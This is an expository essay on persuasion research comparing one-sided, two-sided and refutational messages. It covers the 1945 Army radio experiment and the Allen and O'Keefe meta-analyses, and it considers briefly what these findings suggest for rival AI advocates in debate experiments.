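# One-sided, two-sided and refutational messages: what persuasion research found and what it predicts about rival AI advocates

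## The kinds of message and how their effects are measured

In persuasion research, message sidedness refers to whether someone arguing for a position leaves out the arguments against it, mentions them, or mentions and answers them. Psychologists have run experiments on this choice since 1945, when a research team in the US War Department played two versions of a radio programme to soldiers. Researchers have now made more than a hundred comparisons, some about advertising and some about public questions. These involve one speaker addressing an audience. In more recent experiments, two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, and it is an open question how far the older findings apply there.

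Advice on answering an opponent is much older than the experiments. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle treated the reply to the opponent as part of the argument. He advised that the first speaker should normally make his own case and then refute the other side's arguments in advance, but should start with the refutation if those arguments are very varied. A later speaker should attack the opponent's speech at once, because an audience that has just enjoyed it will not be receptive to anything else. Aristotle also thought refutations were more popular than positive proofs, because opposites are clearer side by side. He assumed that the opponent would also speak, but most of the experiments include no opposing speaker.

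### One speaker, three messages

Suppose a city councillor wants a bus lane on Station Road. She could give a one-sided message, which contains only arguments for the position she advocates:

"Station Road needs a bus lane. At rush hour the buses move at walking pace, stuck behind cars that mostly carry one person. A lane would take ten minutes off the trip to the hospital, and the city would only have to pay for paint and a few signs."

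In a two-sided message the same speaker, still advocating the lane, also brings up arguments against it. If she leaves them unanswered, the message is nonrefutational. She would say everything above and add:

"The lane would remove sixty parking spaces, and the shopkeepers on the street expect to lose trade."

A refutational two-sided message goes on to answer the objection:

"But when the city counted the shops' customers, most of them had come on foot or by bus, and the car park behind the church is half empty on weekdays."

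Many older studies used the label "two-sided" both for messages that mention an objection without answering it and for messages that answer it. Daniel O'Keefe, in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), considered that label too broad. A speaker who only mentions an objection has given the audience a reason to disagree without defending her view, while one who answers it has at least tried to meet her obligation to defend that view.

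These definitions refer to what is in the text, not how the audience takes it. O'Keefe (2003) argued that researchers should always define message types this way, because definitions based on effects make those effects harder to understand. If "two-sided" meant "a message that listeners find fair", for example, researchers would learn nothing from finding that two-sided messages make the speaker look fair.

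A two-sided message need not be balanced. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield report that the Army's "both sides" programme took exactly the same stand as its one-sided version, gave the opposing arguments less room and did not try to make the strongest case for them. Schramm (1960) reprinted their account of the experiment in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

### When the other side has its own speaker

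Now let a shopkeeper speak after the councillor:

"Thirty shops on Station Road depend on passing trade, and this lane removes sixty parking spaces from outside their doors. The city counted our customers in August, when half the regulars were on holiday. And the buses lose their time at the bridge, where there is no room for a lane, not on Station Road."

These two are rival advocates, separate speakers who each argue one side to the same audience. The listener hears about parking in both arrangements but doesn't get the same information. In the refutational message, the councillor chose the objection, worded it, answered it and told the audience how it was resolved. The audience heard nothing about August or the bridge, because no opponent was there to mention them.

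When a rival is present, the objections come from someone who wants them to succeed, and the rival can attack any answer to them. But neither speaker will reconcile the two sides by explaining how many lost parking spaces a ten-minute saving is worth, so the listener has to weigh them alone.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that it is not enough to hear opposing arguments from one's own teachers, along with the teachers' refutations. A person must hear them "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost for them. He also asked how anyone could know that an answer was satisfactory if the objectors had no chance to show otherwise. Mill was writing about what it takes to understand one's own opinion, and he had no measurements, so his argument does not predict which way of hearing opposing arguments will change more minds. Where no sincere opponents exist, he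 thought, people should imagine them and supply them with the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could find. An AI system to which a researcher has assigned a side is closer to this devil's advocate than to a sincere opponent.

Speakers can still answer selectively when they face an opponent. Aristotle says a later speaker may attack the whole of the opponent's speech or only its "most important, successful, or vulnerable points", and his example is someone who began by attacking the silliest argument. If the councillor gets another turn, she may defend the August count at length and say nothing about the bridge. The shopkeeper can bring the bridge up again if he notices and has time.

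Rival advocates can also ignore each other's arguments. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, a study of how to answer people who deny scientific findings, distinguishes advocates who only support their own view from those who attack the plausibility of the opposing view. If both speakers only support their own view, the audience hears two one-sided messages. An experimenter can therefore vary the type of message and the number of speakers independently.

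Who reveals the drawback probably affects trust as well. When the councillor volunteers that parking will disappear, listeners may take it as a sign of honesty because she is conceding a point. If the shopkeeper reveals it instead, the councillor gets no credit for candour and may look as if she had been hiding it. So a finding that speakers gain trust by admitting drawbacks does not directly apply to a contest in which a rival reveals them.

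### What counts as success

"Which message works better?" has at least four meanings, and a message can do well on one and badly on another.

The usual measure is immediate opinion change. The experimenter asks people what they think of the bus lane, has them hear a message, and asks again a few minutes later. This is cheap to run and measures the result most persuaders want, though it can mislead even them. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield found that some opinions had moved further towards the speaker's position some time after the message than immediately after it, which they called the sleeper effect. One explanation they proposed is that people discount a speaker whose motives they suspect, but later remember the argument and forget who made it.

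Source credibility is the audience's judgement of how expert and trustworthy the speaker is. It often helps persuasion, but a message can raise credibility without being more persuasive. In a 1999 review, O'Keefe found that advertisers who mention a drawback without answering it gain credibility but are no more persuasive than advertisers who leave it out. Even so, writers sometimes treat a gain in credibility as if it were a gain in persuasion.

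Measuring resistance to a later attack takes a longer experiment. Two groups of residents might leave the councillor's talk equally in favour of the lane, one having heard the one-sided version and the other the refutational version. A week later, both groups read the shopkeeper's leaflet. If support then collapses in one group and holds in the other, the talks differed in an effect that the first questionnaire could not detect. A persuader who expects opposition should care more about this result than the immediate one.

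None of these measures shows whether listening left the audience better off. To find that out, experimenters would need to measure the accuracy of the final belief, which most of the classic studies did not do. In the Army experiment, for example, the programmes argued that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe, and the researchers counted a soldier as persuaded if he moved to a longer estimate. Japan surrendered within four months of the German defeat. The programmes were not deceptive, since they reflected what most military experts believed at the time, but nearly every soldier they persuaded ended up further from the truth.

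Accuracy is hard to measure because someone has to know the right answer. A trial could settle whether a bus lane on Station Road would cut ten minutes from the journey, but whether the road should have one is partly a question of values, which has no answer key. Experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides, therefore usually use questions with known answers. So do experiments on consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong.

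In the older literature, studies of argument quality come closest to measuring accuracy. O'Keefe summarised these studies in 2002 as finding that people who think harder about a message become more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments, which increases the advantage of strong ones. But the researchers judged the quality of the arguments, not the truth of what the audience came to believe, and a speaker can argue well for a false conclusion.

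### How a message experiment works

To compare two versions of the councillor's talk, a researcher might recruit 600 residents and randomly assign each to hear the one-sided version, the refutational version or no talk. If residents chose for themselves, the groups would differ in other ways too. Bus passengers might go to one talk and drivers to the other. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average before the talks begin.

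The residents who hear nothing are the control group. People's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the talk, such as a bus breakdown, a story in the local paper, or ticking a different box the second time. Suppose 30 per cent of those who hear the one-sided talk move towards the lane and 10 per cent move away, a net change of 20 points. If the control group changes by a net 5 points in the same direction over the same period, the researcher attributes the other 15 to the talk. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield did the same subtraction in 1945, when news from the Pacific was altering soldiers' views from week to week.

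People who have just answered questions about bus lanes may guess why someone is now talking to them about bus lanes, so experimenters who measure opinions beforehand try to hide the connection. Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested whether the same article has different effects when readers trust or distrust its source. They told Yale students that the first questionnaire came from a "National Opinion Survey Council". Five days later Hovland appeared in class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of articles. For example, an article on atomic submarines was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. The students gave their opinions again immediately after reading and once more four weeks later. Of the 223 who took part, only 61 were present on all three occasions. Such losses are common in studies that follow people over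 time.

Most researchers write one message of each type and compare them, so even a careful experiment can mislead because of the particular texts it uses. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), who reviewed research on 30 choices in message design, likened this to comparing one particular man with one particular woman and drawing conclusions about the sexes. If the refutational bus-lane talk does better, the cause may be refutation in general, or just that the councillor had a good answer about parking.

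### Reading the numbers

To compare experiments, researchers need a common unit, because one team may count changed votes while another averages ratings on a seven-point scale. They often use *r*, the correlation between the type of message people received and how persuaded they were. It runs from −1 to 1. A positive value here means the two-sided message was more persuasive, a negative value means the one-sided message was, and zero means there was no difference.

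Most of the effects are small. If two groups are the same size and half of all participants end up agreeing with the speaker, an *r* of .10 means that 55 per cent agree in one group and 45 per cent in the other. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare it to a three-point gap between groups on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, like that of an IQ test. The median of the average effects for their 30 design choices was about .10. The averages for two-sided against one-sided messages are no larger, at roughly .08 with refutation and −.05 without. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) describes an *r* of .05 as very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential in the not-very-long run. A campaign that reaches a million voters might care about an effect that small, but one person trying to convince a neighbour has little reason to.

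The effect size *r* compares two messages with each other, so a small *r* doesn't mean that persuasion hardly works. *r* can be close to zero even when both versions of the bus-lane talk persuade most of the audience.

Small effects are also hard to detect in small experiments. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true *r* of .10, a researcher needs about 780 participants, but the median study in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review had 161. With 161 people, chance alone can easily push the result .15 too high or too low, so two teams studying the same effect may well report opposite findings.

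Meta-analysis is the standard response. The analyst collects all the comparable experiments, converts each result to the same unit and combines them. Guidance from Cochrane, the organisation that reviews medical evidence, explains that most methods are variations on a weighted average. Larger studies generally count for more. Bias in the collected results carries over to the average, so it will be too high if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. If an analyst mixes refutational with nonrefutational messages, two opposite tendencies can cancel out and leave an average near zero that describes neither.

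Two ranges can accompany the average. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, while a 95 per cent prediction interval shows where the effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall. Partlett and Riley (2017), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, say that analysts should ideally report both when results vary from study to study.

The usual model assumes that each study has its own true effect, and that these true effects follow a bell curve around the average. The standard deviation of that curve is τ, and the standard error of the estimated average is SE. The confidence interval is roughly the average plus or minus 2 × SE, and the prediction interval is roughly the average plus or minus 2 × √(SE² + τ²). Adding studies shrinks SE and so narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't shrink τ, because τ reflects real differences between topics,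 audiences and texts.

For example, O'Keefe and Hoeken report 34 comparisons, with 9,330 participants, between stories and other messages. The stories were more persuasive by an average *r* of .067. The confidence interval, .028 to .105, is entirely above zero, so the average advantage is very probably real. The prediction interval ran from −.107 to .237. Together, the two intervals imply a standard error of about .02 and a standard deviation between studies (τ) of about .08, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects roughly follow a bell curve, the message without a story would be more persuasive in about one new case in five.

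Storytelling is typical in this respect. Of the 30 design choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, 22 had an average effect that differed significantly from zero, but only two had a prediction interval that excluded zero.

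## The 1945 Army radio experiment on how long the war would last

By early 1945 the US Army had decided that its soldiers were too optimistic. Many expected Japan to collapse soon after Germany, and reports suggested that this was hurting morale, so the Army issued a directive to impress on the troops how much of the war remained. The directive gave Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield the topic for their experiment, the length of the Pacific war. They wanted an issue with real arguments on both sides, but on which most military experts leaned one way. The three worked in the Experimental Section of the War Department's Research Branch, which, according to the Social Science Research Council, mainly ran controlled tests of programmes meant to explain the war to soldiers. They published the experiment in their 1949 book *Experiments on Mass Communication*.

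### Two recordings, 24 platoons

In both programmes, a commentator argued that the war would last at least two more years. The one-sided programme ran for about fifteen minutes and covered the distances and supply problems, Japan's resources and stockpiles, the large part of the Japanese army that American troops had not yet met, and the determination of the Japanese people.

The "both sides" programme included all of this, presented in the same way, and about four more minutes on reasons to expect a shorter war. These included American naval victories, the progress made while fighting on two fronts, Japan's shipping losses and weaker industry, and the damage that air attacks would do. The writers put each point where it was relevant instead of grouping them together. The commentator argued that the job would be hard even allowing for these points, but he didn't try to show that they were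 false, so the programme falls somewhere between the refutational and nonrefutational types.

In the first week of April, eight quartermaster training companies filled in what looked like a general War Department survey. Enlisted men ran the sessions with no camp officers present, and nobody signed his name. The following week, one platoon from each company heard the one-sided programme at its regular orientation meeting, another heard the "both sides" programme, and a third heard neither and served as the control. The researchers chose the platoons for each programme at random. Immediately after listening, the men answered a second questionnaire, supposedly to tell the producers what they thought of the recording. The researchers matched each man's two forms by details such as his date of birth and years of schooling.

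The platoons turned up at only about 70 per cent strength, and many men missed one session or the other. That left 214 men for each programme and 197 controls. The researchers considered repeating the experiment at another camp but decided that the news from the Pacific was changing too quickly.

### A tie that hid opposite effects

For the main question, each man gave his best guess at how long the war with Japan would last after victory in Europe. A shift of half a year or more counted as a change. The table gives the percentage of men who raised their estimate minus the percentage who lowered it, with the control group's net percentage subtracted.

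| Group | One-sided | Both sides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expected less than two years | 36 | 48 | +12 |
| First expected two years or more | 52 | 23 | −29 |
| Did not finish high school | 46 | 31 | −15 |
| Finished high school | 35 | 49 | +14 |
| Did not finish, expected less than two years | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Did not finish, expected two years or more | 64 | −3 | −67 |
| Finished, expected less than two years | 30 | 44 | +14 |
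| Finished, expected two years or more | 39 | 54 | +15 |

About three in four of the men had initially expected the war to last less than two years, and with that mix the net change across all the men works out at roughly 40 per cent for either programme. But the "both sides" programme did better among men who disagreed with the commentator, and the one-sided programme did better among those who already agreed. Mike Allen, who later pooled this experiment with others, coded the result as an *r* of +.160 for the men who disagreed and −.230 for those who agreed.

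The crossover looks less general in the bottom half of the table. High school graduates moved further after hearing both sides, whether or not they already agreed with the commentator. The one-sided programme did better in only one of the four smallest groups, the men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war, but its lead there was large enough to put it ahead among all the men who agreed. Only a quarter of the men expected a long war and about half had not finished high school, so this group probably contained around 30 men per programme.

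Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield warned that results from their small subgroups were unstable, but they calculated that sampling error would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100. That figure is probably too low. They treated each man as an independent case, but they had assigned whole platoons, and men in the same platoon heard the recording together and talked with each other in the barracks. They had also split the sample several ways before arriving at this group.

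The measure could also count a man as moving in the wrong direction when he still agreed with the commentator. The commentator said *at least* two years, so a man who lowered his guess from three years to two and a half would be counted this way. The −3 for the less educated men who agreed may therefore partly reflect very long guesses coming down rather than men abandoning the commentator's view.

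Later research supports the finding for listeners who disagree. In *Self-perception and the one- and two-sided argument*, Billinghurst (1977) had 80 first-year college women read or write an essay against their own opinion, with another 80 as controls. Two-sided essays changed more opinions than one-sided essays, whether the students read or wrote them. However, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, O'Keefe pooled later studies and found no evidence that one-sided messages work better on sympathetic or less educated listeners.

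### The argument that both programmes left out

Neither programme mentioned Russia. The planners knew this was a weakness, because Russian help was an obvious reason to expect a shorter war, but they could not take a position on whether it would come. Less than a week before the platoons heard the recordings, the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan.

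Listeners rated the "both sides" programme slightly lower than the one-sided one, although the researchers had expected them to find it more complete. A net 54 per cent of the "both sides" audience thought the programme had done a good job of giving the facts, against 61 per cent of the one-sided audience. When the second questionnaire asked which important topics were missing, 23 per cent of those who had heard both sides wrote in Russian help, compared with 13 per cent of those who had heard one side.

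The researchers divided the men who had expected a short war by whether they had counted on a great deal of Russian help. Among those who had, 37 per cent said that the "both sides" programme did a good job of giving the facts, against 53 per cent for the one-sided programme. Among those who had not, the "both sides" programme did slightly better, with 61 per cent against 56. An earlier trial fits this pattern. In March, when Russia was less in the news, 347 infantry reinforcements heard the same two programmes and judged the "both sides" version more complete.

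Hovland and his colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to promise both sides has to include every important opposing argument the audience knows, or the talk may "boomerang". They thought listeners accept an openly one-sided talk as the case for one point of view and don't object to what it leaves out.

The evidence is better for what the men thought of the programme than for how it changed their opinions. The "both sides" programme moved 43 per cent of the men who had counted on Russia and 52 per cent of those who had not, but with only 71 and 79 men in the two groups, chance could easily produce that gap. Even among the men who had counted on Russia, the "both sides" programme led the one-sided programme by seven points.

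### Why it might matter that listeners know the objections

A one-sided message should lose force when listeners already know there are objections, which would explain most of the 1945 results. Men who expected a short war presumably had reasons for it, and better educated men were more likely to have come across arguments on both sides. Those who had left school early and already expected a long war may never have considered the American advantages, so the "both sides" programme may have given them new reasons to doubt their view. Hovland and his colleagues suggested this themselves, but they didn't measure which arguments the men knew, and schooling and initial opinion are rough substitutes.

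The Russian figures don't fit a simple version of this explanation. If a one-sided message is less persuasive whenever listeners can think of something it omits, the one-sided programme should have done worse among men who were counting on Russia than among those who were not. But it moved 36 per cent of each group. Perhaps one more omission made little difference, since all these men expected a short war and already had other reasons to disagree.

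Later researchers tried to control what the audience knew. Godwin Chu's 1967 experiment tested the idea that listeners who know the opposing arguments notice when a speaker skips them and decide that he is slanting the case. Chu found that familiarity with the other side made a one-sided message seem more biased and weakened its effect. Russell Jones and Jack Brehm (1970) varied whether people were aware that the issue had two sides. That awareness made a one-sided message less persuasive but did not weaken a two-sided one. They explained this by reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be taking a choice away from them. A speaker is more likely to provoke it by pushing one answer on an audience that knows there are two.

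Trust did not explain the results in Weston's *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility*, a dissertation from the same year as Chu's article. In a first session, Weston gave 240 undergraduates arguments about civil defence that moved their attitudes in one direction. A week later, the students received a message arguing the opposite. Some versions gave only supporting arguments, while others also rebutted opposing ones. The versions also differed in whether they covered fewer issues than the students had already seen, the same issues, or additional ones.

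Rebutting arguments that the students already knew made the message more persuasive, but adding rebuttals of objections that were new to them made it less persuasive. The type of message had no effect on how the students rated the source, and controlling for those ratings did not change the differences in persuasion. In this experiment, at least, rebuttals could persuade listeners without improving their opinion of the speaker.

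The remaining candidate is counterarguing, in which people think of their own objections as they listen. The three experiments in Hass and Linder (1972), *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion*, bear on it most directly. In the first, they warned 84 undergraduates that a persuasive message was coming and expected it to work better if it acknowledged the counterarguments early, but it worked significantly worse. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 134 people. Hass and Linder traced the result to the passage meant to acknowledge the objections, which was actually a poor attempt to refute them. They concluded that a proper refutation or a plain acknowledgement may help, while an inadequate answer can strengthen listeners' resistance.

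For the third experiment, the researchers chose an issue new to the 150 participants so that they could control who had counterarguments. When they supplied counterarguments beforehand, a message that acknowledged them at the start was more persuasive than one that left them until the end or never mentioned them. When they supplied none, acknowledging objections at the start was the least persuasive approach.

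This experiment is much better evidence than the 1945 subgroups because the experimenters controlled which participants had the counterarguments. Soldiers who differed in schooling or in their opinion about Japan also differed in other ways. The experiment also suggests why the Army's "both sides" programme could help with one audience and hurt with another. In the same four minutes, soldiers who had already thought of an objection would hear it answered, while others would learn of it for the first time.

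### When the listener knows a rival is waiting

Suppose the residents of Station Road are listening to the councillor and know that the shopkeeper will speak next. They know there is a case against the bus lane, but some may not know any of the arguments. For those residents, the experiments have conflicting implications. Jones and Brehm's result suggests that a one-sided talk will do badly, because everyone in the room knows there are two sides. Hass and Linder's third experiment suggests that the councillor would be unwise to open with the lost parking if residents have no objections in mind. Residents who park on the road every day have already thought of it, and both results favour raising it with them. In either case, a weak answer about the parking could be worse than simply admitting the loss.

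An announced opponent may also change what people expect of the first speaker. If the 1945 researchers were right that audiences tolerate gaps in an openly one-sided case, audiences should tolerate them more easily when someone else is there to fill them. The councillor might then lose less by leaving out the parking than she would if she spoke alone. But claiming to cover both sides and missing something might hurt her more, because the shopkeeper can point out the omission. None of these experiments tested this, because none told the audience that an opponent would speak.

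Billinghurst recounts that Hovland and his colleagues also could not test how the two programmes held up against an opposing one, because the demands of the war made the soldiers unavailable.

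## Five decades of comparisons pooled: the meta-analyses of Allen and O'Keefe

By the late 1980s, researchers had compared one-sided and two-sided messages dozens of times, and some results favored each kind. Mike Allen, a communication researcher, collected 26 of these studies for *Meta-Analysis Comparing the Persuasiveness of One-Sided and Two-Sided Messages* (1991). He expressed each result as a correlation (*r*) and found a mean of .041, a very slight advantage for two-sided messages.

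Allen then separated the studies by whether the speaker answered the objections. The mean effect was .076 in the 19 studies where the speaker did and −.060 in the six where the speaker did not, so in those six the one-sided message did better on average. The overall mean of .041 was positive mainly because about three quarters of the studies happened to use refutational messages. A speaker who relied on that overall mean and mentioned a drawback without answering it would, on average, have made her message less persuasive.

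### What an *r* of .076 amounts to

If the two groups are equal in size and half of all listeners agree with the speaker, an *r* of .076 means that 53.8 per cent agree after the refutational message and 46.2 per cent after the one-sided one. Allen described the advantage as about 20 per cent. The gap is only 7.6 percentage points, so his figure makes sense only as a ratio, and even then it is slightly high, since 53.8 divided by 46.2 is 1.16, or 16 per cent more people persuaded. A gap of 20 listeners in every hundred would require an *r* of .20, more than two and a half times the one Allen found.

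Ratios of this kind also depend on how persuasive the messages are overall. If *p* is the share of all listeners who end up agreeing, the gap between the groups is 2*r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). With *r* still at .076 but only one listener in ten agreeing, the gap shrinks to 4.6 points, 12.3 per cent against 7.7, yet the refutational message persuades 59 per cent more people. If nine in ten agree, the gap in points is the same, but the refutational message persuades only 5 per cent more. So a claim that one kind of message is some percentage "more effective" means little without the two success rates.

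### All three messages in one experiment

The researchers who wrote refutational messages chose different topics, speakers and audiences from those who wrote nonrefutational ones, and any of these differences might explain why Allen's two averages have opposite signs. Averaging more studies doesn't remove this problem, so it is better to compare all three kinds of message within one study.

Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, compared the three types of message in three replications to check Allen and Jackson's 1987 meta-analysis. Refutational messages persuaded most, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. The effects were consistent across 17 different messages, so the ranking is unlikely to have come from one speaker who happened to have a good answer.

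### O'Keefe's 107 comparisons

Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) pooled 50 years of experiments with 20,111 participants and covered about four times as many comparisons as Allen's review. He gives the averages for the two types in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*. The overall average in the table comes from O'Keefe and Hoeken's 2021 reanalysis of the same data in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*.

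| Two-sided message compared with one-sided | Allen: studies | Allen: mean *r* | O'Keefe: studies | O'Keefe: mean *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | 19 | .076 | 42 | .08 |
| Nonrefutational | 6 | −.060 | 65 | −.05 |
| All | 26 | .041 | 107 | −.002 |

The averages for refutational and nonrefutational two-sided messages barely changed between Allen's meta-analysis and O'Keefe's. This matters most for nonrefutational messages, for which Allen had only six studies and O'Keefe had 65. The overall average, however, fell from slightly positive to zero.

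Nearly all of that fall comes from the mix of studies. Refutational messages made up 76 per cent of the studies that Allen sorted by type but only 39 per cent of O'Keefe's. Weighting O'Keefe's averages for the two types by Allen's proportions gives an overall figure of .76 × .08 + .24 × (−.05) = .049, close to what Allen reported. Weighting them by O'Keefe's own proportions gives .39 × .08 + .61 × (−.05) = .001. If researchers tested only refutational messages from now on, the overall average would climb towards .08 without any listener responding differently. The overall average therefore reflects what researchers chose to study more than whether a speaker should mention the other side.

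Summaries of this research often blur the distinction between two-sided messages that refute the opposing arguments and those that only mention them. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a popular account of O'Keefe's review, reports that two-sided arguments beat one-sided ones across message types and audiences before adding a proviso about how to present the opposing view. But in most of the 107 comparisons, the two-sided message did not refute the opposing arguments, and messages of that kind do worse on average.

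O'Keefe also separated advertising from other topics. Refutational messages generally raised the speaker's credibility and persuaded more people, whereas advertisements that left a drawback unanswered raised only credibility. If those advertisements had an average effect on persuasion close to zero, nonrefutational messages on other topics must have averaged below −.05, since that was the average across all 65 studies. On a public question like the bus lane, leaving an objection unanswered therefore probably reduces persuasion more than the overall average indicates.

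O'Keefe's review is old but still appears to be the largest meta-analysis of sidedness. O'Keefe and Hoeken searched for meta-analyses up to November 2019, kept the one with the most results for each design choice, and used his for sidedness. They left out Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising because its list of results counted some message pairs or groups of participants more than once. No meta-analysis of sidedness larger than O'Keefe's seems to have appeared since their search.

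### What the next message will do

The reanalysis put the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall average at −.035 to .030, so the average is almost certainly close to zero. The prediction interval runs from −.277 to .273. At the upper end, 64 per cent of people would agree after the two-sided message and 36 per cent after the one-sided message. At the lower end, those figures would be reversed.

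Together, the two intervals imply that true effects vary from study to study with a standard deviation of about .138. If these effects follow a bell curve around zero, nearly half of all new comparisons should have a true effect larger than .10 in either direction. That is the typical average effect for the 30 design choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined. So sidedness can easily matter for a particular speaker and text, but it is hard to know which version will persuade more.

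Part of the spread must come from mixing refutational and nonrefutational messages, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of how much. Their averages differ by .13, and the two types make up 39 and 61 per cent of the studies, which produces a variance of .39 × .61 × .13², or about .004. The total variance between studies is .138², or about .019. Whether the speaker answers the objection therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and the rest is between messages of the same type.

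If the remaining spread is the same for both types, a new refutational message would have an expected effect of .08, with a range of roughly −.17 to .33, and the one-sided version would be more persuasive about one time in four. A nonrefutational message would beat its one-sided version about one time in three, despite its negative average. These are approximations, and the spread may be wider for one type than the other. But O'Keefe and Hoeken found much the same thing across persuasion research when they looked at results under particular conditions, such as one type of audience or one variety of message. Of 52 such averages that differed significantly from zero, 49 had prediction intervals that included effects in both directions. When they specified a second condition, the same was true of 69 out of 72.

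This seems to conflict with the consistent results that Allen and colleagues got across their 17 messages. One team's messages and audiences are probably more alike than those in 107 comparisons spread over half a century, which may fully explain the difference. A test on 17 messages may also have been too weak to detect real differences between them.

Two studies from 2026 illustrate this variation. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, recruited 543 adults through a Chinese research platform and showed them a false claim that pregnant women should not have the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The one-sided correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe, while the refutational one first acknowledged common worries about it and then answered them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed that pregnant women can safely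 have the vaccine. The average was 5.65 after the refutational correction and 5.34 after the one-sided one, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or an *r* of about .13.

The researchers also varied the label on the correction, attributing it to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission, or to no particular source. The advantage of answering the worries was .47 points with the chatbot label, .33 with no source and .15 with the health authority. Chance could easily have produced the differences between labels, since only about 90 people saw each combination of text and label. The experiment gives no evidence that refutation works differently when readers think an AI system wrote the message, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

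The other study, *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), found that overall, two-sided messages changed reported beliefs no more than one-sided messages did. In its three experiments, with 1,124 participants in all, people whose beliefs conflicted with the science on homeopathy read about the scientific consensus against it. The two-sided messages also mentioned isolated findings in homeopathy's favour. Neither study's result is surprising given the prediction interval. O'Keefe and Hoeken think researchers in this field should routinely expect apparent failures to replicate, because the effects themselves differ between studies.

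They advise persuaders to choose what works better on average. Answering an objection is more likely to persuade than ignoring it, and ignoring it is usually better than raising it without answering it. But a campaign with time to test both versions of its message on its own audience will learn more from a large enough test than from the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn against assuming that the benefits of several good choices add up. Even if refutation and storytelling each help a little on average, nobody knows whether a refutational story would help twice as much.

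They concede that researchers may not yet have found the conditions that matter, because a meta-analyst can only use what is easy to record from the original reports, such as the topic or the age of the audience. The quality of the rebuttal is an obvious candidate. Hass and Linder found that a weak rebuttal could backfire, but the meta-analyses put weak and strong rebuttals in the same refutational category.

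### Does it matter whether the audience already agrees?

Allen rejected what the 1945 results had suggested, that a one-sided message works better on people who already agree with the speaker. He pooled the results for favourable audiences and got a mean *r* of .002 from 2,952 people, which looks like firm evidence that one-sided and two-sided messages persuade a friendly audience equally well.

But 1,600 of those people took part in a single study. Because Allen weighted studies by size, it carried more than half of the weight in the average. Without it, the figures he printed for the individual studies give a mean of about −.065 for the remaining 1,352 people. That would be a small advantage for the one-sided message, in the same direction as the 1945 result but far weaker than the −.230 Allen calculated for the soldiers who had agreed with the commentator.

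The large study measures its own effect more precisely than any small one can, which is a reason to keep it but much less of a reason to let it determine the average. When true effects differ between studies, a precise measurement of one is weak evidence about the others. The standard model for this weights each study by roughly 1/(τ² + 1/*n*), where *n* is the number of participants and τ is the standard deviation of true effects between studies. With a τ of .138, as in the full set of 107 comparisons, a study of 1,600 people counts about one and a half times as much as a study of 100, compared with 16 times as much under Allen's weighting.

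The −.065 estimate is uncertain too. Sampling error alone gives it a margin of about .05 either way, and real differences between studies would widen that. So Allen's data don't show whether initial opinion matters. O'Keefe's finding that neither initial position nor education made much difference rests on more studies and is the better reason to doubt the old rule about friendly audiences. That finding leaves open whether knowing the objections matters, and Hass and Linder's third experiment suggests it does.

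### Two explanations for the opposite effects

Allen tested two accounts of why sidedness matters. One came from the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the issue. In this model, people who are willing and able to think hard about a message are persuaded mostly by the quality of its arguments, while others rely more on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

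When a listener is thinking hard, an objection the speaker answers becomes another argument for the speaker's side and removes a doubt the listener might have raised. If the speaker leaves the objection unanswered, it is an argument for the other side, made by someone with every reason to play it down. This fits the positive average effect for refutational two-sided messages and the negative one for nonrefutational ones. When a listener is barely following, the arguments in either kind of message should have little effect, although the speaker may seem fairer or better informed for mentioning both sides.

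However, the model is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify in advance what makes an argument strong. When a refutational message fails, a defender of the model can say the refutation must have been weak. To test the model properly, researchers would have to rate how strong the refutations are before the experiment and then vary how hard people think about them.

According to the discounting hypothesis, which resembles the idea Chu tested in 1967, listeners who know there is another side attribute its omission to bias and discount what they hear. By itself, this would make both refutational and nonrefutational two-sided messages more persuasive to such listeners than one-sided messages. But nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones on average, which counts against discounting as a complete explanation.

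Trust may still be part of the explanation. Admitting a drawback could earn trust but also give people a reason to disagree, and O'Keefe's results for advertising seem to fit this pattern. Answering the objection would then let the speaker keep the trust and undo some of the damage. The averages are compatible with this account, but they can't show that any listener actually reacted this way.

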